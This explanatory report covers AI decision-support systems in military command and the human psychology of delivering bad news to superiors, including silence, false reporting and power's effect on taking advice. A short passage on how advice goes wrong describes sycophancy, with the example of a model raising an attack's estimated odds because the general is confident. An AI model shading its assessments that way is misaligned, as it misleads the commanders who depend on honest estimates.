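# Machine advice that contradicts military commanders: candour, deference and command authority

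## What does it mean for a machine to contradict a commander?

A military decision-support system is software that informs, forecasts or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces have long used such systems, including weather models, early-warning systems and mathematical simulations of whole campaigns. Recent systems also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so an officer can type a question in ordinary English and get a summary of enemy movements, a ranked list of targets or a draft plan.

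A machine's answer to a commander will sometimes be an unwelcome assessment, meaning a judgement or probability that counts against what the commander believes, prefers or has already decided. Human advisers have always faced this situation. It requires candour, which means telling a superior what one believes to be true and relevant, including what the superior would rather not hear. Whether software can do the same job depends partly on how commanders and their advisers work.

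### How a plan reaches the commander

Swain and Pierce (2017), in *The Officer at Work*, give a standard definition of command as the authority that a member of the armed forces lawfully exercises over subordinates through rank or assignment. It does not require the commander to be the best-informed person. A captain who tracks enemy artillery all day may understand it better than the general does, but the general still decides where to attack, with which units, at what risk and when to stop. Command authority is this recognised right to decide and be obeyed, which does not depend on the commander being likely to be right.

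A commander has a staff of officers who gather information, prepare options and advise but do not decide. Richards and Arrington explain in *The Machine Staff* (2026) that staffs exist because no one person can absorb changing intelligence, the state of friendly units, the terrain and supply problems while also having to make decisions on time. Each staff section therefore tracks part of this information and keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated judgement of whether the current operation is going as intended and whether the next one can be supported.

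These judgements feed into the commander's own estimate of the situation. Vego (2018), in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, describes the estimate as the reasoning by which the commander considers every factor bearing on the mission to choose a course of action, which is one of the plans open to the force. Vego insists that the commander alone should be responsible for that decision, and calls it more an art than a science.

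The US Army has turned the reasoning into a fixed sequence, the military decision-making process. The staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, tests each against a likely enemy response and compares the results. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the orders. In *Military Decision-Making Process*, an introduction to the Army's handbook on the subject, Kuczynski (2023) presents the sequence as a way to create the conditions for effective decisions, and adds that it works only if the commander takes part.

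In practice, staffs brief the commander at almost every step, which Vego takes as a sign that the commander is not involved enough. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) reports that observers of recent exercises often saw staffs fail to supply the information that decisions required. A commander who depends on briefings learns what several layers of people chose to include, and those people may well know by then which course of action the commander likes.

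### Reporting, warning, recommending and refusing

People use "contradict" for several different acts, and a system that performs one of them need not perform the others.

The mildest way for a system to contradict a commander is to report a lower probability of success than the commander hoped for. It is the mildest because the commander or the staff asked how likely the plan was to work, and the answer includes no instruction.

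A system can also warn a commander without being asked. For example, software that monitors supply reports might calculate that the tanks will run out of fuel before they reach the objective, and send an alert to the commander's screen although nobody had asked about fuel. The news may be no worse than if the commander had asked, but somebody had to decide in advance what is serious enough to justify an interruption and who should receive the alert.

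Recommending against the commander's favoured plan goes further than forecasting its outcome, because a recommendation also depends on values. An even chance of success may be acceptable if delay would lose the war, but reckless if a safer plan is available. Software that ranks the commander's preferred option second has a built-in weighting of casualties, time and ground, whether or not anyone has examined it.

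Finally, a system can refuse a task, such as drafting an order or producing a target list. A developer can impose similar limits by contract. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) reports that Anthropic, whose language model Claude ran inside the Pentagon's targeting software, disagreed with the department over the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then gave government agencies six months to remove the company's technology. Refusal and contractual limits restrict what a commander can do with the tool, and refusal belongs to a separate debate about obedience and control. Machine advice consists of reporting, warning and recommending, which leave the commander free to go ahead.

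### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 show a senior officer

Several countries are interested in such software. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) mentions Chinese army requests for command decision-making models and a French product that combines a wargaming tool with machine learning. Three American systems show the range of software now reaching headquarters.

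The Maven Smart System, made by the data-analytics company Palantir, grew out of a 2017 experiment in searching drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it now combines sensor data, satellite imagery, intelligence on enemy troops and information on deployments. When an operator spots a threat, the software assesses the available assets and presents the commander with options for a strike. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, so more of a headquarters' information now passes through one product.

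Maven's largest test came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. A News, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Maven, with Claude built into it, proposed hundreds of targets during the preparations, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also analysed the results of strikes afterwards. US forces hit roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts that pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave the total as 13,000 targets in 38 days, as quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September.

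A system cannot contradict a commander about whether a war is being won if nobody built it to assess that. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), observed that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. In late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. On Feldstein's account, a commander could get an excellent answer about what to hit next but no assessment of whether the campaign was working.

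GenAI.mil is closer to an office tool. The Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, opened the platform in December 2025. Its announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), named Google's Gemini as the first model on it. ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok followed on 31 August 2026, by which time the platform had 1.7 million users, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). It handles unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, and officials do not intend its models for combat. It still reaches commanders indirectly, because a general who never opens GenAI.mil may read its output in wording that a staff officer has accepted. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, for example, used it to produce a complete operations order for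 an exercise in six weeks with nine writers, work that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

Agent Network, which the department launched in June 2026, is closer to the decision. It consists of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, but do not select or strike targets on their own. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the network is to recommend courses of action. Because it scans continuously, Agent Network is the best suited of these systems to warn a commander unasked. How much of it works is unclear. In August Kane and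 Chaudhry reported that the department had missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and had made no statement on their status.

The department promised options in its announcement but did not mention odds. Proposals more often include the goal of stating a plan's chance of success. Probasco and colleagues list this as a suggested use but advise particular caution, since few battlefield models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, describe one vendor's plan, from Scale AI, for agents to run thousands of simulations overnight so that the commander's choice rests on "probability-weighted analysis". Software intended to disagree also exists, at least as research. Probasco and colleagues describe REASON, a US intelligence programme designed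 to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions.

### The DASH-3 experiment

The most quoted evidence that software can do a staff's planning work comes from the US Air Force. In September 2025 it held DASH-3, the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, at the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis's unclassified site in Las Vegas. Over two weeks, seven teams of developers, six from industry and one from the centre, worked with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain to generate courses of action for problems in a simulated battle. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, to unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled and drifting Navy vessel.

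The headline figure of 97% refers to the quality of the plans. In the Air Force's own release, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, gave it as the share of the best tool's plans that were viable and tactically valid. The gain in speed was "up to 90%". People typically took around 19 minutes and produced plans of which 48% were viable; the software took less than one minute. (Going from 19 minutes to one would save about 95% of the time, so the speed figures are approximate at best.)

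The comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance, and Ohlund gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and outside their normal training, giving them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because of security rules, everyone worked with unclassified approximations of real data. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the 97% result had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages into a form its software could use. None of the six company tools was ready for operational use, and generating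 courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan.

The humans would probably score higher with familiar problems and real data, and the machine would probably score lower without the preparation. The Royal Australian Air Force's summary of the preceding experiment, DASH-2, is consistent with this. In that experiment, the machine's recommendations were faster and more numerous than those of the human staff, but only comparable in accuracy. Even so, a tool that produces mostly workable plans in under a minute is useful to a staff. One DASH-3 operator described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

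For the question of contradiction, the meaning of "viable" matters more than the margin. Richards and Arrington use it to mean that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A viable plan can still have a poor chance against a capable enemy, so the 97% figure does not measure the odds of winning. The task also involved producing new plans, which is different from telling a senior officer that a plan already in favour is likely to fail. DASH-3 did not measure the latter.

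### How advice and its reception go wrong

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. For example, a sycophantic model might raise its estimate of an attack's chance of success after a planner types that the general is confident, even though nothing about the enemy has changed.

Automation bias is the human error of following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known it. Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates invite this deference. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. An officer who ignores a bad system shows neither, so one has to know how good the advice was before calling the response a bias. Whether officers tend towards one error or the other is a question for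 experiments.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 attacks given a 70% chance of success will succeed. One battle can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because a plan with a 70% chance of success should still fail about three times in ten.

### The general, the staff and the 45%

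Suppose a general favours attacking a town before enemy reinforcements arrive. The staff has prepared several courses of action, including this one, and gives the attack a 70% chance of success. The headquarters' decision-support system, using the same definition of success, gives it 45%, which would make failure more likely than success. How far the general should move towards the lower estimate depends on the track records of the staff and the system, and on how much of their information overlaps.

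If the general asks for the system's figure and gets 45%, the system has reported an unwelcome probability. If nobody asks and an alert appears during the briefing, the system has given an unrequested warning. If the screen also shows advice to wait for another brigade, the system has recommended against the favoured plan. The general can still order the attack in each case, but doing so against the system's assessment or recommendation is an override, for which the general is responsible.

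## Why do subordinates keep bad news from their superiors?

The general who wants to attack the town has two estimates of the chance of success, 70% from the staff and 45% from the software. The staff officers may not believe their own figure. The intelligence officer may privately think the odds are even but have said nothing in the planning meeting, and the supply officer may have called a fuel shortage "manageable" because the general seemed keen. If staffs often hold back like this, a machine that reports its estimate plainly is useful even when it has no better information than they do.

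Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argue that powerful forces in many organisations cause large numbers of employees to withhold information about potential problems. The term describes a pattern across an organisation, in which many people know about a problem but those in charge hear little about it. Several mechanisms could produce this silence, and they call for different remedies.

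### Reluctance to carry bad news

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they did not cause it and have no boss to fear. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, short for "Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to separate the effect of the news being bad from other things that might influence a messenger, such as the recipient's earlier behaviour or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message.

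*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes a field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried either good or bad news for a stranger, and the news was either important or unimportant. When it was important, people returned more of the good-news cards than the bad-news cards, except in Madrid. A finder who threw a card away had nothing to fear from the addressee, so fear of the recipient can't fully explain why people withhold bad news.

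Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, studied what worries people who have to deliver bad news. He asked 360 students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time, and that the friend then asked in person, by text or by email if they knew it. The analysis used the 309 students who correctly remembered how the friend had asked. On a seven-point scale, average reluctance to tell was 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. How the friend asked made no difference. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did, and fear of making a bad impression did not clearly predict it.

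At work the balance is probably different, because Dibble's students were imagining a friend with no power over them. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews older research in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting upwards. Those who wanted promotion or did not trust their superior were most likely to do this, although the findings were inconsistent. A colonel who hopes to become a general may therefore play down bad news even to an approachable superior.

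### Fear and futility

Milliken and colleagues also interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time management classes at a large urban university. They worked in fields such as consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and advertising, and had been in their jobs for an average of four years. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a superior. Yet about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, so silence was not confined to timid people or oppressive workplaces.

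The interviewees often gave more than one reason:

| Reason for staying silent | People out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Too little experience, rank or time in the job | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 12 |
| A hierarchical structure or unsupportive culture | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
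| Worry about harming or embarrassing someone else | 8 |
| A distant or unsupportive superior | 8 |

Punishment ranks lower among the reasons for silence than one might expect. Milliken and colleagues suggest that being labelled a troublemaker matters so much because people need their colleagues' help to do their jobs. Someone with that label is told less and gets less cooperation, then does worse work and loses still more credibility. On a military staff, an intelligence officer who repeatedly spoils the operations section's plans could lose influence in this way even if the general never punishes anyone.

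The belief that speaking up is futile needs a different remedy than fear does. A commander can sincerely promise that nobody will suffer for objecting, but an officer who has seen the last three objections go unanswered still has no reason to raise another. People also learn these beliefs from each other. Of the 34 who had stayed silent, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uneasy about raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet by seeing what happened to someone who spoke up.

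The sample was small, at 40 people, and they were fairly young and were recalling past events. Milliken and colleagues think the figure of 34 is more likely to be too low than too high, since American management students like to see themselves as outspoken. But the researchers had recruited volunteers by announcing that the study was about speaking to superiors, which may have attracted people with a story to tell. A larger survey on a related question is consistent with this finding. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

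### Unspoken rules about when to speak

Some people stay silent without weighing the risk. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied what employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They first interviewed people in a large corporation, who held back even suggestions that would have helped the company, and then used a survey to check whether the same beliefs occurred elsewhere. In two further studies, they developed questionnaires for five of the beliefs, and the answers improved predictions of who stays silent.

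A blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five beliefs that discourage subordinates from speaking up. One is that the boss identifies with current practice and will take a suggestion as personal criticism. Another is that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution. The others are that one should not go over the boss's head, that one should not embarrass the boss, and that speaking up harms a career.

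Most of the unspoken rules against speaking up would pass for good manners in a headquarters. A planning officer who suspects that the enemy has moved its guns, but can't prove it, may keep quiet out of respect for the general's time. The rule that one needs solid data before speaking is especially harmful in war, because a warning is most useful early, when the evidence is still thin. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people sometimes experience their unwillingness to speak not as intense fear but as "a sense of inappropriateness". If a commander asks whether anyone is afraid to speak, officers who are holding something back could therefore honestly answer "no".

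The origin of these rules is less clear. Morrison and Milliken describe beliefs that people in an organisation come to share. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, measured the beliefs in four organisations and found that members of the same team did not hold especially similar ones. The beliefs also stayed stable when he primed people to feel anger or fear, and they helped explain why people kept quiet even after accounting for personality and workplace. (In another of his studies the beliefs failed to predict speaking up, though he concluded that the task had measured willingness to help instead.) If Glassenberg is right, officers bring these rules with them from earlier superiors, so even a new commander who welcomes disagreement will at first meet silence.

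### Silence in the cockpit

An airliner's cockpit is more like a military command than an office is. The captain has the final say, the first officer has a formal duty to monitor the captain's decisions, and both may die if they make a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The Board identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge somebody else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them. In 53 cases, the Board had already named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

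Crews failed to challenge 28 of the 51 errors in tactical decisions, but only 11 of the 73 procedural errors. If a captain forgets to switch on the transponder before take-off, the first officer can point it out and nobody will argue. If a captain continues a bad approach instead of climbing away to try again, the first officer has to question the captain's judgement, and the Board suggests that first officers may fear that this will look like a challenge to the captain's authority. Of the 28 unchallenged decision errors, 20 were failures to act. In these cases there may be no obvious moment to object, so the first officer waits, hoping the captain will act soon. A staff watching a general fail to call off a stalled attack would have the same difficulty.

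The Board could not tell whether first officers had noticed an error and said nothing or had not noticed it. This weakens the comparison, because a bad decision is harder to recognise than a missed item on a checklist. The study also covers only accidents, so it leaves out the flights on which a first officer spoke up and the captain listened.

Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, avoided the first problem by asking crews about times when they had something to say. The 1,751 crew members reported staying silent in half of these episodes. Pursers, who lead the cabin crew, and first officers were silent most often, and captains least often. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure. Office workers also described the first two in the interviews.

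If subordinates stayed silent at this rate, a quiet briefing would be hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the plan to attack the town has a serious flaw that the supply officer would notice, and that this officer never raises false alarms. If the officer always reported such a flaw, silence would mean there was none. If the officer reports it only half the time, silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 18%. If five such officers decide independently whether to speak and all stay quiet, the chance falls to about 1%. But if all five are quiet for the same reason, for example because the general has already praised the plan, their silence is no stronger evidence than one officer's.

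In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that crew members had voiced concern about a hazard in all but two. They conclude that we can't assume accidents come from a failure to speak up, and that it also matters whether anybody listens.

This conflicts with the Board's findings less than it seems to. Noort and colleagues found that somebody spoke up at some point in almost every accident, while the Board looked at whether each error was challenged. A first officer can mention the fuel once and then let several later chances pass. In one of the Board's cases, the captain failed to relate the remaining fuel to the time and distance to the airport, and the first officer did not express concern in time. The recordings are still strong evidence against the idea that junior pilots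 stay silent until the crash. People seem to speak up more when they are in immediate danger, though perhaps too late or too mildly to change the captain's mind.

### Training, psychological safety and leaders who ask

Airlines have tried to raise candour mainly through crew resource management (CRM), which dates from the early 1980s and trains crews to share information, question each other's decisions and use everyone's knowledge. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's description of the official US guidance, a full programme combines classroom teaching, regular simulator practice with feedback, and reinforcement by instructors and managers in everyday flying. The Board also suggested that the pilot at the controls should sometimes make a deliberate mistake in the simulator, because otherwise a competent captain may give the first officer nothing to challenge.

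CRM probably helps, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. The official guidance warned that improvements in attitude tend to disappear without repeated training. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined accidents at the ten major US airlines from 1983 to 1995 and found about 15 in which pilots had not applied CRM principles correctly, but that figure can't show how many accidents the training prevented. Bienefeld and Grote found that crews stayed silent half the time, even after decades of CRM. Noort and colleagues found that speaking up and listening had changed over the years, but only in settings with low power distance, where people are less ready to accept unequal power as legitimate. They take this change as a sign that the training partly worked, though such settings presumably need it least. Because so much else in aviation changed over the same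 decades, it is hard to credit any improvement to CRM alone.

Psychological safety, a broader idea associated with Edmondson's research, is the shared belief in a team that members can admit a mistake, ask a question or challenge a superior without suffering for it. It doesn't require the team to be gentle or to agree. Noort and colleagues review studies, many of them in simulators and laboratories, in which juniors spoke up more or sooner when leaders encouraged them or used inclusive language, and less or later when leaders listened poorly. Noort and colleagues also warn that effects found in controlled settings can change in size, and even in direction, in the field.

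Leaders who ask directly for bad news should make it easier to give. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* reports that the more courageous people think a behaviour is, the less often it happens, which suggests that commanders would do better to lower the courage required than to praise it. An officer needs less courage to describe the most likely way a plan could fail when asked than to interrupt the general to criticise it. But asking does not remove the reluctance. In Dibble's experiment, the friend always asked, and the students were still very reluctant to say that the friend had failed. A direct question does mean that the subordinate has to answer or evade it and can't stay silent.

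### False reports in the US Army

Soldiers also send their superiors reports they know to be false. For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras, two retired Army officers at the US Army War College, spoke with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, and with military and civilian staff in the Pentagon. They concluded that officers lie while carrying out routine duties.

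The main cause they describe is that units have more mandatory training than time to complete it. A War College study in 2002 found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Admitting that the training had not happened was seldom acceptable, so units reported that it had. In one squad of nine, the "smartest" member took an online course nine times so that everybody had a certificate. Another unit covered its quarterly training on preventing sexual assault with one sentence over the radio.

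Other false reports concerned things a commander might need to know to fight. One captain reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, while believing that they would all break down if anyone ordered them to move. Some troops did not report contact with the enemy, because every contact required a PowerPoint account that they thought useless. American officers who rated the readiness of partner forces gave low marks at the start of their own deployments and higher marks near the end. The ratings therefore partly measured how far the officers were through their deployments, and software that used the ratings to forecast a partner's performance would inherit the error.

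The people who received such reports often knew they were unreliable, an arrangement Wong and Gerras call "mutually agreed deception". But knowing that reports are inflated does not restore the missing information. If every unit reports 90%, a general who subtracts 20 points still can't tell which units have working vehicles.

Fear only partly explains why subordinates keep bad news from their superiors. The officers mostly said that the requirements were foolish, or that they were protecting their soldiers and getting on with the mission. Wong and Gerras use the term "ethical fading" for the way people stop seeing such a choice as a moral one, helped by phrases like "checking the box". Careers also mattered. One officer pointed out that a company commander who truthfully reports 85% compliance looks like a failure when every other commander claims full compliance.

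Officers disagree about which reports are important enough to require honesty. Several said that they took care over requests to evacuate the wounded and over information that a commander would use to make a decision. Some thought it acceptable to hide the accidental firing of a weapon, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline. One captain falsified how far a lieutenant with a possible brain injury had been from a bomb, so that nobody would order an evacuation during a handover between units. The captain believed that keeping a leader with the soldiers would save lives, but the false report also took a medical decision away from the people responsible for it.

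Wong and Gerras do not say how they chose the officers or how many made each admission, so their work can't show how common false reporting is. The discussions usually began with denials, and the admissions came after about 20 minutes. By then the officers may have relaxed enough to be honest, or they may have worked out what the interviewers wanted to hear. As early as 1970, a War College study found inaccurate reporting at every rank it sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general. Most of the examples, however, concern compliance with rules, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a staff officer would tell a general that a favoured plan will probably fail.

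### Does a legal duty to obey change the findings?

Soldiers, unlike most employees, have a legal duty to obey lawful orders, but this duty applies only once the commander has given an order. Staff normally give their assessment before then, so an officer who tells the general that the attack will probably fail has not disobeyed anyone. The Army also officially prizes honesty. In a survey that Wong and Gerras cite, 93% of more than 20,000 respondents said their own values matched the Army's, which include integrity and personal courage.

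Military service probably encourages silence in less direct ways. The officer who hears the bad news may also write the messenger's evaluation and influence the next posting. Some of the colleagues whom Milliken's interviewees described had resigned, but a soldier can't do that in the middle of a deployment. Morrison and Milliken's model also predicts more silence in more centralised organisations. This suggests that civilian studies understate the problem in armed forces, but none of those studies compares soldiers with civilians doing similar work, so the size of any difference is unknown.

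Soldiers might be more candid than civilians because staff officers have a formal duty to advise and because military work is dangerous. The duty helps, but first officers had a formal duty to monitor their captains and often failed to challenge them. Danger may help too, since the crews in Noort and colleagues' cockpit recordings nearly always said something when their lives were at risk. But when a headquarters is planning next week's attack, the people who would suffer from a bad plan are mostly somewhere else, and the staff can put off an objection until tomorrow's meeting.

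The reasons for silence therefore apply to armed forces better than the rates of silence do. Wong and Gerras warn that subordinates who report honestly risk being labelled malcontents or slackers, and the office workers feared something similar. But there is no good basis for assuming that staff officers stay silent half the time, as airline crews do.

Remedies also need adapting. CRM was designed for a crew of two or three who can rehearse an emergency in an afternoon, while a large staff produces its advice over days and through several layers. A commander could still use the deliberate mistake, by putting a serious flaw into an exercise plan and seeing whether anyone points it out. Wong and Gerras focus on the Army's demands, and recommend fewer requirements, more checking by sample or audit in place of officers' signatures, and leaders who aim for full compliance but accept a report of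 85%. The last is probably the hardest, because if a commander asks for honest figures and then rebukes the first unit to report 85%, the other units will learn to report 100%.

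## What do leaders do with assessments they do not want?

Suppose the supply officer does tell the general that the attack on the town will probably run out of fuel. The general might change the plan, ask for more evidence or go ahead anyway, and might also decide that the officer is a pessimist and leave them out of the next meeting. Psychologists have run experiments on how people feel about those who bring them bad news, and on whether power makes people less willing to take advice.

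### Disliking the messenger

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people react to those who deliver bad news but are not to blame for it. In one, described in Big Think's *"Shooting the messenger" is a real condition, explain scientists*, participants could win an extra $2 in a random draw, and those who lost found the messenger relatively unlikeable. In an imaginary scenario recounted in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019), people disliked the nurse who gave the bad news, not the nurse who stood by.

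John and colleagues think this happens partly because people want to make sense of chance events, and the messenger is the nearest person to blame. Their other results fit this explanation. Participants disliked messengers more when the bad news was unexpected, and those who disliked the messenger tended to believe the messenger had wished them ill. Telling participants that the messenger meant well reduced the dislike.

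These experiments measured whether people liked the messenger, not whether they believed the message. A general can resent the supply officer and still order more fuel. John and colleagues also found that the effect is distinct from the reaction to information that people merely disagree with. Participants could not dispute a lost draw, but a general can dispute most unwelcome assessments in a headquarters because they are forecasts. The results therefore apply most directly to reports of things that have already gone wrong, such as the loss of a convoy.

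### Power and advice

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) measured how far people move from their own estimate towards an adviser's. The measure, called the weight on advice, is the distance the person moves divided by the distance between the two estimates. It is 0 if the person ignores the adviser and 1 if they adopt the adviser's figure.

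In one experiment, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars, then spent about two minutes writing about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. They then saw an adviser's guesses, which were always correct to the nearest dollar, and could revise their own. On average, the weight people gave the advice was 0.19 after writing about having power, 0.26 after writing about meals and 0.28 after writing about lacking power. The high-power group was also more confident in its first guesses, although these were no more accurate than the low-power group's.

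With these weights, the general who believes the attack has a 70% chance of success and hears 45% from the software would lower the estimate to about 65% when feeling powerful, and only slightly further, to about 63%, when feeling powerless. Averaging the two original estimates, which See and colleagues recommend when it is hard to tell who is more accurate, would give 57.5%. Nearly everyone discounted the advice heavily, and people who felt powerful discounted it somewhat more.

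Another experiment asked 126 students to guess university tuition fees and gave them real advice of varying quality from earlier participants. The high-power group again gave the advice less weight, 0.19 against 0.25. Its final guesses were off by $10,015 on average, against $8,748 for the low-power group. If power made no difference to accuracy, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that power makes people less accurate. The evidence that power makes people waste advice is better. Simply averaging their first guesses with the adviser's would have reduced the low-power group's average error by $498 and the high-power group's by $1,542.

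See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, and asked their co-workers how open each was to advice. People who reported having more power at work were rated slightly less open, but only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as whether co-workers thought the person was a good leader. Co-workers tended to rate people who took advice as better leaders. A general who worries that accepting advice looks weak may therefore be mistaken, though co-workers may also just rate people they like highly on everything.

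*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports the more worrying finding that powerful people stop distinguishing between good and mediocre advisers. In one of its four experiments, 199 students guessed people's weights from photographs, then saw guesses from an adviser who had been either in the top 5% of an earlier group or average. Participants who had recalled lacking power ignored the average adviser on 31% of their judgements and the expert on only 7%. Participants who had recalled having power ignored the average adviser 53% of the time and the expert 56% of the time. This second group also felt more competitive with the expert than with the average adviser.

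In the last experiment, all 202 participants recalled having power. Those who expected to compete with an expert adviser in a later task ignored the expert's advice on 39% of judgements, compared with 15% for those who expected to cooperate. If this holds in a headquarters, a commander would probably listen more to an expert who seems to be helping the plan succeed than to one who seems to be proving the commander wrong.

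This paper's findings warrant caution. In May 2025 Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure after allegations of data fraud, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*. The allegations concerned other papers, and Gino has denied wrongdoing. But Many Co-Authors, a project in which six of Gino's collaborators traced who had handled the data in their joint work, lists her as involved in data collection for all four of this paper's experiments. The effects are also surprisingly large. In Tost and colleagues' version of the coin-jar task, the high-power group gave advice a weight of 0.14 and the low-power group gave it 0.63, a gap more than five times the one See and colleagues found. See and colleagues' separate data support the general claim that power reduces advice-taking, but the claim about experts needs an independent replication.

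Writing about power for a few minutes is also a poor proxy for commanding a division. A general has decades of experience and may have good reasons to discount a junior officer's advice. See and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that power may matter less if the advice arrives before the leader has formed a judgement, and more if the leader has publicly committed to one. Several of the historical cases below fit this suggestion.

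### Eisenhower and the weather

The Allies planned to land in Normandy on 5 June 1944. On the night of 3 June and again early the next morning, Group Captain James Stagg, the chief meteorologist at General Eisenhower's headquarters, forecast strong winds and low cloud for 5 June. Some ships had already sailed, and General Montgomery, who commanded the ground forces, was willing to go anyway. Eisenhower postponed the invasion. On the evening of 4 June, Stagg forecast a short improvement, and Eisenhower chose 6 June. The landings succeeded in rough but manageable weather.

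Stagg's forecasters had disagreed, with an American team more hopeful about 5 June than the British ones. Stagg turned their arguments into a single forecast that the commanders could use. Eisenhower also had some reason to trust it, because he had asked Stagg for practice forecasts in the preceding weeks and could compare them with the weather that followed. Accepting the forecast also did little harm, since a day's delay was a nuisance for the ships at sea but the tides were still suitable on 6 June.

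### A war game, an enemy count and a troop estimate

In May 1942 the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway as a tabletop war game. An umpire rolled dice for an American air attack on the Japanese carriers and scored nine hits, which sank two carriers. Rear Admiral Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, was running the game. He cut the hits to three, so that only one carrier sank, and later let that carrier take part in the next phase. In the real battle a month later, the Americans sank all four carriers of the Japanese striking force.

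The story comes mainly from a book by two Japanese officers, Fuchida and Okumiya, and Okumiya was the umpire. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully have since shown that Fuchida's account of the battle itself is unreliable in important places. Ugaki's ruling is also easier to defend than it sounds. The hits he overruled were dice results for bombers based on Midway, and in the real battle those bombers did not hit a single carrier; planes from the American carriers did the damage. Ugaki also had later phases to rehearse, which would have been difficult with half the striking force sunk. If the story is true, the worse mistake was leaving the plan largely unchanged after the game had shown how exposed the carriers were.

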